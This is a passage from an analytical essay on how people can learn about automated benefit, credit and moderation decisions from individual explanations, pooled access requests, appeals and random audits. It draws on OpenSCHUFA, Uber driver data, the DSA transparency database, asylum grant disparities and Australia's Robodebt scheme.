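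Douglas objects that Shapley values and similar methods only approximate the reasoning of a complex model, with no guarantee that they are accurate or consistent. He concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only for models simple enough to trace from input to output. His conclusion seems too strong for counterfactuals, because the agency can check them by running the altered case through its software. If the case passes, the counterfactual is true, however opaque the model is. His objection is stronger against attributions such as Shapley values. Nannini also cites research that found explanation methods unstable and without any standard framework for evaluating them.

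Even an accurate explanation of either kind describes only how the system behaves at or near one case at one time. The counterfactual formula contains one claimant's facts, one pass mark and one version of the scoring rule. An attribution compares her with other claimants, who may be selected by the outcome of their claims, such as only those who succeeded, but it shows only how her score differs from theirs. If the supplier changes the rule in April, a letter sent in March describes software that the agency no longer uses. A claimant who then cuts her earnings by €100, as the letter implied she should, might apply again and still be refused.

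### Two pass marks

The claimant learns from her letter that she scored 48 and that the pass mark was 50. Two versions of the agency could have sent this letter. In version A, everyone has to reach 50, while in version B, people who apply through another office have to reach 55.

Suppose each office handles 1,000 applications with the same distribution of scores, where 300 are below 50 and another 100 are at least 50 but below 55. In version A, each office refuses 300 people. In version B, her office refuses 300 and the other refuses 400. She receives an identical letter in both versions, and its explanation is true in both.

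Neither method of explanation would reveal the difference between the offices. The counterfactual search finds changes that would have got her the grant, and applying through the other office wouldn't have, so the search won't return it. The attribution divides up her score, which doesn't depend on the office. A man who scored 52 at the other office could learn of the difference if the search may vary the office, because he would have got the grant at hers. But if the agency treats the office as fixed, his letter will say only that he needed three more points, which is also true.

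She might have a legal argument that the letter in version B is incomplete. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation to make clear which personal data were used in the decision, and the office she applied through is arguably part of that data because it determined her pass mark. If a court agreed, the agency would have to tell her that 50 was the mark for her office. That would be a useful clue, but she still wouldn't know that the other mark was 55 or that it had excluded 100 people.

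### The bouncer problem

The agency has told the truth in all of these examples. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) consider what a person can detect when an organisation lies. They imagine a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. This is illegal, so he gives each person a false reason that they are likely to accept.

In their model, a system decides yes or no using two kinds of feature. Legitimate features are those its operator is willing to mention, and discriminatory features are those the operator wants to hide for legal or commercial reasons. An operator that lies about its reason must still give one that is true of the person and fits the decision she received, so the bouncer can't blame white shoes if she is wearing black ones.

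A lying operator can meet these conditions every time. It first decides the case by its real rule, including the hidden features. It then finds a second rule that uses only legitimate features and gives the same answer for this person, and explains that rule to her. Such a rule always exists. If she was refused, the crudest one refuses anyone with exactly her legitimate features and admits everyone else. More plausible rules are easy to find, because every rule that admits her has an exact opposite that refuses her, so half of all possible rules based on legitimate features agree with any given decision. A single explanation therefore cannot reveal the lie.

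A second response can expose a false explanation. In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, two guests arrive at a club in disguise and wearing socks, one aged 49 and the other 62. The club admits the younger guest and refuses the older one, blaming his disguise. If the disguise were the real reason, the club would have refused both. They call two people with identical legitimate features but different results an incoherent pair. They prove that only a rule that uses hidden features can produce such a pair, and that every rule of this kind produces at least one. Testing every combination of features would therefore show whether the operator is lying, but real systems have far too many combinations. Testing only some of them can expose a lie but can't prove that the operator is honest.

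They also measured how rare these pairs might be. They trained 30 small neural networks on a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers and treated four features as hidden: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. They then took 50 customers left out of the training data, gave each one the hidden features of the other 49 in turn, and checked whether the credit decision changed. It changed 4.25% of the time when they swapped all four features, but 0.27% of the time when they swapped sex and personal status alone.

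If each test has a chance $p$ of exposing the hidden rule, then $n$ independent tests will expose it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At those rates, a 99% chance of finding at least one pair takes about 107 tests when all four features vary, and about 1,704 for sex and personal status alone. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which match a 99.9% chance.) Exposing a system that used the hidden features less often would take more tests. Le Merrer and Trédan add that an operator can limit the number of queries or block the people who send them. A benefit claimant who sent an agency 107 invented claims could also be prosecuted for fraud.

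The proof assumes a fixed rule that always gives the same result for the same input, and a benefits programme may not have one. Drift or the randomness in a language model can give two identical claimants different results. In version B, a score of 52 passes at one office and fails at the other, so the two offices would also produce incoherent pairs if the office did not count as a legitimate feature, even though both letters are true. So if two claimants match on every reason the agency has given but receive different results, something else must have caused the difference, and somebody has to find out whether it was discrimination, a software update or chance.

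The impossibility result also applies only to someone who sees nothing but the system's answers. An inspector who can read the agency's code, check its logs and run test cases on a copy of the software has much more evidence. This makes the power of courts and data protection authorities to demand withheld material more important. CK could tell that something was wrong because the company's account of her good credit did not fit the refusal. If the company had invented a reason that did fit, she would have had no evidence against it.

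### What the claimant can do with it

An individual explanation is still useful, above all for correcting facts. Under the GDPR, the claimant can get a copy of her data and have errors corrected. If the agency recorded her earnings as €1,100 but her payslip shows €1,000, she can tell from the counterfactual in her letter that the error mattered, because earnings of €1,000 would have brought her score to 50. Without the letter, she might have found the mistake but not known whether it was worth an appeal.

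The explanation also gives the claimant grounds for that appeal. The Court of Justice reasoned in CK's case that the rights to state a point of view and contest a decision cannot fully protect people who don't understand the reasons for it. Once the claimant knows the reasons, she can argue that a fact is wrong, that the agency misapplied its own rule, or that the rule is unlawful. The agency has also committed itself to a reason that other people can test. A guest turned away for wearing white shoes has a good argument if someone else is let in wearing them, and claimants who pool their access requests can look for the same kind of inconsistency.

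Finally, the explanation gives some sign of who made the decision. Article 15(1)(h) requires the agency to say whether automated decision-making took place, and Article 86, where it applies, requires it to describe the AI system's role. If the answer shows that an outside supplier produced the score, the claimant can send the supplier a request too. If the agency replies that a caseworker made the decision, she can ask what the caseworker looked at apart from the score. If the agency says the caseworker looked at nothing else, she has some evidence that it drew strongly on the score, and can argue under the SCHUFA judgment that the decision was automated.

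## Pooling individual explanations to find a pattern

Claimants who compare their letters can learn more than any of them could alone. Whether they learn how the programme as a whole operates depends less on the number of letters than on which claimants share them and what information each letter contains.

### How many decisions a comparison needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that the fictional agency's refusal rate has risen from 20% last year to 22% this year. She draws a random sample of decisions from each year and compares the refusal rates. Two samples will differ a little by chance, so she needs enough decisions to distinguish a real rise from random variation.

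She must decide how much risk of error to accept. Testing at the 5% level means that, if the rate has not changed, she has a one in twenty chance of wrongly concluding that it has. A power of 80% means that, if the rate really has risen from 20% to 22%, she will detect this four times in five. The usual formula for the number of decisions she needs from each year is:

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2 \,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

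Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates, and $p(1-p)$ measures how much a single yes-or-no decision varies. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and reflect the risks she accepted. They are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. With her figures, the formula gives:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.16 + 0.1716)}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

She therefore needs about 13,000 decisions in total. She would need about 25,600 from each year to detect a rise of one percentage point instead of two. The agency decides about 8,300 claims a month, so she would have to read most of the files from March and May to find out whether an April update had caused a two-point rise.

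Large changes are much easier to find. The refusal rate for self-employed people rose from 20% to 30% while the overall rate stayed the same, and an auditor could detect that with about 290 self-employed claims from each year. But she has to think to check self-employed people. If she tests twenty groups at the 5% level, she should expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

### People who ask are not a random draw

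The formula is valid only if every decision has the same chance of entering the sample. Letters collected from people who asked for an explanation do not meet this condition, because refused claimants have more reason to ask. Suppose 10% of refused claimants request an explanation and send it to a welfare charity, but only 1% of successful claimants do. The charity receives 2,000 letters about refusals and 800 about payments. Refusals make up 71% of its letters, although the agency refused 20% of claims.

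The bias may not cancel out when the charity compares two years, because it can change between them. Suppose a newspaper reports on wrongful refusals, and 12% of refused claimants now ask instead of 10%. Refusals rise to 75% of the letters even though the agency has changed nothing. Without the article, a real rise in the refusal rate from 20% to 22% would have taken them only to 74%. Collecting ten times as many letters would not help, because a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

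The charity also wants to know how many refusals were based on double-counted holiday pay. It receives payslips from 500 of the 20,000 refused claimants and finds the fault in 75 cases, so it knows that the fault affected at least 75 people. The fault might have affected all of the other 19,500 or none of them, so the true share is between 0.4% and 98%. Any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about the claimants who did not send payslips.

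A few volunteers' letters can be enough to prove that the payroll feed has a fault. If the software applies a fixed rule and the letters list every fact it uses, they can also help to work out the rule, even if the volunteers are unrepresentative, because the rule applies to them too.

### What each letter has to record

In the hardship grant example, a claimant could not tell from a single letter that the two offices had different pass marks. Two letters are enough if one gives a pass mark of 50, the other gives 55, and each names its office. If the letters leave out the office, the claimants can see that the pass mark varies but not why.

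A letter also needs a date, so that people can compare decisions from March with those from November. It should give the software version too, because an agency might try an update at one office first, and the date alone may not identify the version. The letter should also say whether a caseworker or the software made the final decision. Otherwise, if caseworkers start reversing more of the software's refusals in May, an outsider might think the software is refusing fewer people.

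### Credit files from volunteers

In early 2018, two German campaign groups asked people to request their files from the credit bureau SCHUFA and donate copies. The groups hoped to work out how SCHUFA calculated its scores. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA*, which explained the project to potential donors, lists optional questions on topics including their age, gender, country of birth, income and postcode.

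Open Knowledge Foundation Germany (2018), the other organiser, counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA but only about 3,000 donated files. Journalists at Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of them, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, although the figure in Spiegel's own headline was 2,800. Many donors had poor scores even though their files contained nothing negative. For almost a quarter of donors, SCHUFA held at most three pieces of information. Age, sex and frequent moves seemed to affect the score, but the organisers could not say how and did not work out the formula.

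A credit score is a prediction, and some people with clean records later fail to pay. Bad scores for people without debts or defaults therefore do not prove that the scoring procedure is broken, although the organisers concluded that they did. To test the predictions, the organisers would have had to find out which donors later failed to pay.

*Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), an article in the banking magazine *bank und markt*, makes a different criticism, citing SCHUFA's calculation that the sample covered just 0.0042% of the 67.5 million people in its records. This objection is weak because the sample-size formula does not include the size of the population. A random sample of 2,800 files would usually measure a 20% rate to within about one and a half percentage points. The article's better point is that the donors came mainly from particular social groups, as the organisers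 admitted. The magazine suspected that many had donated because they had poor ratings, which would help to explain why the project found so many poor ratings.

The organisers had planned to recruit people from groups missing from the donated files. But after the GDPR, which strengthened the right of access, took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA gave people much less data than before. The project could not use the new files, and the donations ended.

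The project could prove one of its findings from a single file, without a representative sample. SCHUFA kept several versions of its scores for the same person, and in one case two versions differed by up to 10 per cent. A customer's score could therefore depend on whether her bank had moved to the newer version.

SCHUFA now offers a score of 100 to 999 points based on twelve criteria, which it describes as completely transparent. But according to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, only around 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched, and SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. So it is again difficult to compare refusal letters that mention "your SCHUFA score" without giving the version.

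vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from Germany's federation of consumer organisations, uses complaints about the switch that consumer advice centres recorded from March to May 2026. People reported that their ratings had fallen although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One said that the old system had upgraded him and the new one had marked him down a day later. His behaviour probably changed little in a day, so the change in method is a more likely cause. But SCHUFA says that old and new scores are not directly comparable, so part of the apparent fall may come from the new scale. The report also says that its cases cannot show how common the problem is, since advisers recorded the ones that stood out.

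Pooled files can also begin to show which businesses rely on a score, while one person's file lists only the companies that asked about her. The privacy group noyb (2025) combined the results of 2,440 access requests to CRIF, another credit agency, and identified over 40,000 queries from around 550 companies between 2018 and 2025. CRIF had supplied a credit score in response to 28,392 of them.

### Following the same drivers through a change

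Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had to go to court for their data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that both companies had wrongly rejected requests from drivers in the United Kingdom. The Ola drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score" and how the company allocated journeys, among other things, while the Uber drivers had asked about pricing and the system for matching drivers with passengers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also held in both cases that PDF files did not count as machine-readable data. Extracting thousands of trips from PDFs is slow and unreliable, which makes pooling harder. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with an April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to dismissed drivers, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection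 rights* (2023).

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supported the drivers, also makes data requests on their behalf. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used the replies for 258 UK drivers to study what happened after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023. The replies covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Uber had previously taken a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Under dynamic pricing, it sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and drivers' weekly reports no longer show the fare.

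Uber said that its share of fares had remained stable, and the average was still 25%. But the median share rose to 29%. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of expensive trips. An individual driver would have struggled to discover this, and the average did not show it.

Binns and colleagues also followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after the change. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, with 93 drivers worse off and 21 better off. Because the group was the same in both periods, this comparison avoids the charity's problem with the newspaper article. But the drivers were volunteers, who may have had more trouble with Uber than other drivers. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed over the period, so Binns and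 colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing alone caused the fall in pay.

The 1.5 million trips also contain less information than 1.5 million random ones would, because trips by the same driver tend to be similar. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trips per driver, about 5,800 on average, and $\rho$ measures how similar one driver's trips are to each other. Even if $\rho$ were just 0.01, the 1.5 million trips would give about as much information as 25,000 independent ones.

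Binns and colleagues also tested, in effect, for drift. They trained models on one year's trips to predict drivers' pay from facts such as distance and time of day, then tested them on another year's trips. They measured accuracy with R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023, when dynamic pricing began. One trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on trips from 2024, so pay had apparently settled into a new pattern.

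An auditor could run a similar test on benefit decisions, but she could not identify the cause from a sudden drop in accuracy alone. The model trained on 2019 data also failed on 2020 data, when the pandemic changed demand. Yet the same model scored 0.83 on 2024 data, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had changed every earlier pattern. Some of the drop in 2023 may come from unusual features of the 2022 data.

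In February 2022, the "original fare" field in those data apparently stopped recording what the passenger had paid, and it did not do so again for a year. The researchers therefore lost a year of data on Uber's share, even though they had checked the figures with individual drivers. The files also contained no trip number, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by time. For the same reasons, letters from a benefits agency would need stable definitions and a case number.

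The result can also depend on how terms are defined. Uber drivers' average pay from 2020 to 2024 was £29.46 an hour if working time includes only the time after a driver accepted a job, as Uber counts it, but £15.98 if it also includes waiting for a job, as a British employment tribunal held.

Pooling is harder still if nobody knows when the software changed. *FairFare* (2025), an American project to help labour organisers, gathered 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between January 2017 and November 2024. Uber does not publish a timetable of changes to its pricing models, and it may have used different models in different areas at the same time, so the project reported averages for the whole period. A version number on each ride would have let it compare pricing models.

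### When the letter omits the automated step

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas, including visitor visas, by complexity. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility in simple cases. Officers make every refusal, and the department says these officers do not see the software's rules or analysis. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published assessment of this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit about their experiences.

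They collected 3,227 posts from five forums, dating from June 2021 to September 2025. A program grouped most of the posts into 42 topics. Three topics directly concerned temporary resident visas and accounted for about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. In one post, someone describes a friend who applied for a visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend declared C$1,500, and an officer refused him because his finances were insufficient for the trip. The writer asks, "Is this not enough?" Other applicants discussed how much money to show, whether owning property would help, and whether a US visa would speed things up.

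Applicants helped each other prepare applications, but they could not discover the criteria behind the decisions. Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative, and they suggest that people in unusual circumstances get less useful advice. Even a representative collection of refusal letters might not have revealed the criteria. The refusal in the transit case contains an officer's reasons but not how the software sorted the application, and pooling letters cannot reveal a step that none of them record.

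The applicants knew how long they had waited, so they compared waiting times as well. One said the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, while another had received a decision after 270. But someone who waits 400 days has more time to post about it than someone who waits 100, so the forums probably make long waits look more common than they are.

The software may also have changed while people were comparing results. A review by Canada's National Research Council endorsed retraining the models every three months. If the department did this throughout the period, the posts cover about 17 versions, and applicants had no way to know which one had sorted their application. Das and colleagues also warn that applicants who tailor their applications to what they think the criteria are may give officers more to verify, which could delay later applicants.

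### A public database of reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act collects individual reasons without relying on volunteers. When an online platform removes a post, hides a listing or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. The platforms are private companies, but a benefits agency could file its decisions in much the same way.

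The database already held 2.8 billion statements on 20 January 2024, a month before the duty expanded beyond the largest platforms, according to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied more than 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and compared how companies said they moderated content. Google Shopping filed 52% of the statements, while X filed 0.03%. TikTok reported that software made most or all of its decisions, whereas X reported no automated decisions. Across all platforms, companies cited their own terms of service for 99.8% of decisions and illegal content for 0.2%.

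The reasons were much less informative. Platforms have to describe the facts behind each decision and can use up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping used the same standard text in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok did so in 98.5%. Facebook and Instagram each used only two sentences, saying that either the content or the account had violated the terms of use. The optional field for a link to the relevant law or term was empty 99.9% of the time. AliExpress gave more specific explanations but wrote most of them in Chinese, which makes them harder for European regulators to compare with other platforms' statements.

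Standard fields make statements easy to count, but researchers can count only what the fields contain. In January 2024, the database had 33 fields for content decisions, eight of which were always mandatory. The fields covered the date of a decision and whether software had made it, but not the software's version or whether the platform later reversed the decision. The database also had no field for how users could challenge a decision, although the Act requires platforms to tell them.

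A more basic limitation is that the database contains only restrictions. It has no record of posts that a platform reviewed and left alone, so nobody can use its billions of statements to calculate the share of posts that a platform restricts. A collection of every refusal letter from the benefits agency, with no letters about payments, would have the same gap. The auditor could calculate a comparable share from 13,000 random decisions.

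Even dates can mislead. Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms took an average of 458 days to restrict content posted before the database opened, but only 3.9 days for content posted afterwards. They describe this as a significant speed-up, perhaps because companies had improved their practices or prepared for the new law. But the sample ended on 28 November, 64 days after the database opened, so that was the longest newer content could have stayed up before being restricted, while older content could have been up for years. The averages would therefore differ greatly even if platforms had not become any faster.

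Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined 195 million statements from social media companies in the database and found inconsistencies with the companies' own transparency reports. Those reports must include the error rate of automated moderation, according to Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*. The database doesn't provide that rate, and researchers could find the inconsistencies only by comparing the two sources.

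Researchers are still working out how the database's broad categories correspond to the rules that platforms apply. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses large language models to match the categories with platforms' terms and conditions. A good match could suggest which rule a platform probably relied on, but it could not supply facts about the post that the platform never filed.

### What the charity could learn

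If its letters were detailed enough, the welfare charity could prove that the payroll feed counted holiday pay twice or that the two offices had different pass marks. It could also find two households with the same recorded facts that the agency treated differently in March and November. These findings would hold even if only the angriest claimants had written in.

The charity could not work out the refusal rate, and it would hear nothing from people who gave up without asking for an explanation. It would also learn little from refusal letters about how often caseworkers overrule the software, because when a caseworker reverses a refusal before the agency sends its decision, the claimant gets her money and has no refusal letter to donate.

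To answer these questions, someone with access to the agency's records has to choose the files. Suppose the charity takes its 75 cases of double-counted pay to the auditor, who draws 500 refusals at random and finds the same fault in 75 of them. She can estimate, with 95% confidence, that the fault affected between about 2,400 and 3,600 of the 20,000 refused claimants. The charity also found 75 cases in 500 files, but it didn't know about the people who had not written, so it could say only that the number was between 75 and 19,575.

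## Learning about a system from appeals and complaints

The charity had to rely on people who volunteered their letters. A tribunal receives disputed decisions without having to ask for them, and it can overturn the ones that are wrong. Lawyers often defend giving reasons for individual decisions on the grounds that a claimant who knows why the agency refused her can appeal, and that the agency learns to decide better from successful appeals.

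Her appeal can succeed without the agency learning anything from it. Suppose that 5% of refused claimants appeal, including 150 of the 3,000 whose holiday pay was double-counted. Even if the tribunal corrects the earnings in all 150 cases and orders the agency to pay, the agency will still owe money to the other 2,850. The feed will also double-count holiday pay again next year unless someone connects the cases and repairs the feed.

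### Hearings and accuracy

American law relied heavily on hearings after *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case in which the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their benefits. New York already offered a hearing after benefits stopped. Its rules required the hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within another 12. According to the judgment (reprinted by Open Casebook), lawyers conceded in court that officials did not meet these deadlines.

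Simon, in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration*, points out that the Court's idea of fairness centred on individuals seeking relief for themselves from adjudicators who were separate from ordinary administration. That separation protects claimants from the officials who refused them, but it also means that an adjudicator who discovers an error does not run the payroll feed that may have caused it.

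The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974) that hearings could not secure accuracy across a mass programme. Hearing officers learn only about the decisions that people appeal. Many wrongly refused claimants never appeal, because they don't know they have a case or have nobody to help them. Claimants don't appeal against payments they should not have received, so hearings miss errors in their favour. And a hearing officer's job is to decide the case in front of her, so the caseworker who made the mistake may never hear about it. Mashaw concluded that due process should include competent management, with agencies regularly checking a sample of their decisions and correcting the causes of the errors they find.

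At the fictional agency, 1,000 appeals would include 150 cases of double-counted pay. A reviewer who drew 1,000 decisions at random would expect to find only about 30, because most of those decisions would be to pay. But her sample, unlike the appeals, would show how common the fault was, and it could also include people the agency paid but should have refused.

Mashaw developed the argument in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a book about the US Social Security disability programme, which pays people who cannot work. Officials might aim to apply the rules accurately at a reasonable cost, to meet a client's needs as a doctor would, or to hold a fair contest before an independent judge. He thought a programme of this size should mainly pursue accuracy at a reasonable cost. He described an agency's manuals, supervision and quality checks as a kind of internal law that affects many more claimants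 than the courts do.

Sampling, however, protects claimants as a group and gives no remedy to a claimant whose file the reviewer does not select. That claimant may also have a right to be heard, even if hearings do not improve the programme's average accuracy. Mashaw's argument is a strong one against relying on appeals alone, but it gives no reason to abolish them.

### Quality review that did not improve decisions

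Mashaw's proposal depends on agencies checking themselves honestly. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues examined how three US federal agencies had tried to do this. They tested one programme in detail, at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals against decisions about their benefits.

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, explains how the review worked. The Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by a team of staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. Because the selection was random, the reviewed cases should have resembled the others in every other respect. If review had worked, a smaller share of them should have led to successful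 appeals.

The researchers examined data on nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the Board's target for "accuracy" worked against correcting errors. This could happen because a board that reports the share of drafts without errors gets a better figure when its reviewers find fewer errors. Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers.

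The comparison could have missed some of the memos' effect because the same judges wrote the reviewed and unreviewed opinions. If a memo taught a judge to avoid a mistake in all her later cases, both groups of opinions would have improved. The Board's records make such learning seem unlikely.

This evidence weakens the idea that an agency will manage itself well if left alone. It does not weaken the case for random samples, because the researchers could not have shown that the programme failed if the Board had not selected cases at random. Ames and colleagues want to combine internal management with outside intervention and oversight by the people the decisions affect. They base their proposals on a pilot that one of them designed while in charge of quality review at the Board.

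### Reasoned decisions and unequal odds

A reviewer who reads every decision carefully can also miss a fault that shows only when the decisions are compared. An American immigration judge has to decide whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth and whether her story, if true, meets the legal test. Two conscientious judges can answer these questions in opposite ways and both give sensible reasons.

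*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared judges' results instead of their reasons. Its data included about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. Two New York judges who shared a suite of offices granted 5% and 96% of Albanian claims. In Los Angeles, one judge granted asylum to 9% of 117 Chinese applicants and a colleague to 81% of 118.

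Within each court, administrators assigned nearly all cases without regard to their merits, so judges hearing applicants from the same country should have had similar mixes of cases. With more than 100 cases per judge, chance could not plausibly explain gaps this wide. But a Colombian refused by the stricter Miami judge would not have learned from that judge's reasons that a colleague granted 88% of Colombian claims. A newspaper journalist and an asylum law website had obtained the records through freedom of information requests.

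Appeals did not reveal the pattern either. The Board of Immigration Appeals kept no figures on how its individual members voted, although single members decided most asylum appeals. The share of asylum appeals that the Board decided in the applicant's favour also fell abruptly, from 37% in the 2001 financial year to 13% the year after, around the time that the Attorney General removed several members and required shorter opinions. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could not say which rate was closer to justice.

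Grant rates can show that similar people face different odds, but not who deserved asylum, because the most generous judge in a court may be the one deciding correctly.

Some of the contrast they report between asylum offices comes from how they define an outlier. They call an official an outlier if her grant rate differs from the office average by more than 50% of that average. By this test, 31 of 52 officers (about 60%) were outliers in a regional asylum office that granted 15% of Chinese claims, compared with about 7% of officers in one that granted 72%. In the first office, any officer who granted more than 22.5% of claims was an outlier. In the second, no officer could be an outlier for generosity, because she would have had to grant more than 108%. The Miami figures do not depend on this measure.

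Similar disparities had already appeared outside asylum, in Social Security disability hearings. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite a 1972 article in which 26 of 252 examiners reversed between 21% and 30% of the refusals they reviewed, while another 19 reversed between 66% and 80%. This supports Mashaw's doubts, because appeals cannot make a programme consistent if their results depend so much on who hears them.

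Publishing the figures has not solved the problem. TRAC, a research group that collects federal records, found in a later analysis, *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, that individual judges' refusal rates in San Francisco ranged from 9.4% to 97.1%, and that the gap had widened since its 2016 report. These figures combine all nationalities, so the comparison is rougher than the one for Miami. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues disagree with people who accept disparities as a necessary consequence of having independent judges. They reject quotas because nobody knows the right grant rate, and recommend better hiring, training and appellate review instead.

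### Robodebt

The fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme was a rule that the software applied to everyone, and a tribunal could identify it from one case. The scheme began in 2015 to recover alleged overpayments of welfare benefits. Many part-time and casual workers had to report their income every fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency, because it affected how much they could receive. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software averaged a person's annual earnings from tax records over the fortnights of the year and compared this average with the income the person had reported.

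Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. According to an article in Austaxpolicy by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, it fails for students in particular because the Australian tax year runs from July to June and does not match the academic year. Suppose a student receives benefits from July to December, when she earns nothing, and then earns $2,000 a fortnight from January to June. She earns $26,000 in the tax year, which the software averages to $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job.

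Under a simplified benefit rule, she gets $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. Someone earning $1,000 would get only $50. The alleged debt is:

$$D = \sum_{t \in T} \left[\, b(r_t) - b\!\left(\frac{Y}{26}\right) \right] = 13 \times (500 - 50) = 5{,}850$$

Here $T$ is the set of fortnights in which she received benefits and the average exceeded her reported income. The income she reported for fortnight $t$ is $r_t$, her annual income is $Y$, and the benefit for someone earning $x$ is $b(x)$. The software would calculate a debt of $5,850, although Centrelink had paid her exactly what it owed.

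The department would then ask her to explain the discrepancy. If she did not reply, or if her explanation was unsatisfactory, the department would assume that she owed the money and that the overpayment was her fault. It would also add a 10% "recovery fee" (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*), bringing her debt to $6,435. Before Robodebt, an official reviewed the most suspicious discrepancies by hand and often asked the employer for more information. Robodebt left that work to the recipient, sometimes for income from as far back as 2010–11.

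Departmental lawyers had warned in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The inquiry found that the proposal a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The department ran a pilot that year and opened its online platform in September 2016.

### Why the tribunal's rulings changed nothing

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, decided a case about a debt based on averaged tax data. He put questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered. He held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. The Canberra Times reports that he ruled the same way four more times that year. His reasoning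 was about the method, so it applied to everyone whose debt was based on averaging.

But he sat in the tribunal's first tier, which held hearings in private and did not publish its decisions. Its rulings, unlike a court's, did not bind other members. The second tier usually published its decisions, but a case reached it only if one side asked for another review. The recipient had won, so only the department had a reason to ask.

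The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling. It also failed to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although Kyrou says its duties as a government litigant required it to. In May 2018, someone in the department advised against challenging another decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department could therefore decide whether anyone else found out that it kept losing.

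Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. The department kept using averaging because not every member had rejected it. But the Canberra Times reports that the inquiry found those 114 decisions, unlike Carney's, did not consider the relevant law.

The 431 decisions were also few compared with the size of the scheme. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. That is more than 880 people for each decision that questioned averaging. Accepting defeat in individual cases would have cost the department very little.

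The rulings did not reach the people in the department who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme. The inquiry found that the head of the department did not hear of the adverse decisions either, although the law required the department's head to have due regard to relevant decisions.

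Complaints were no more effective than appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates the government's conduct, opened an inquiry after public criticism of the scheme. In April 2017, a month after Carney's first ruling, the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. It also found that another official had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and it cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. An investigator who depends on an agency for information may know less than a tribunal member who has one recipient's file.

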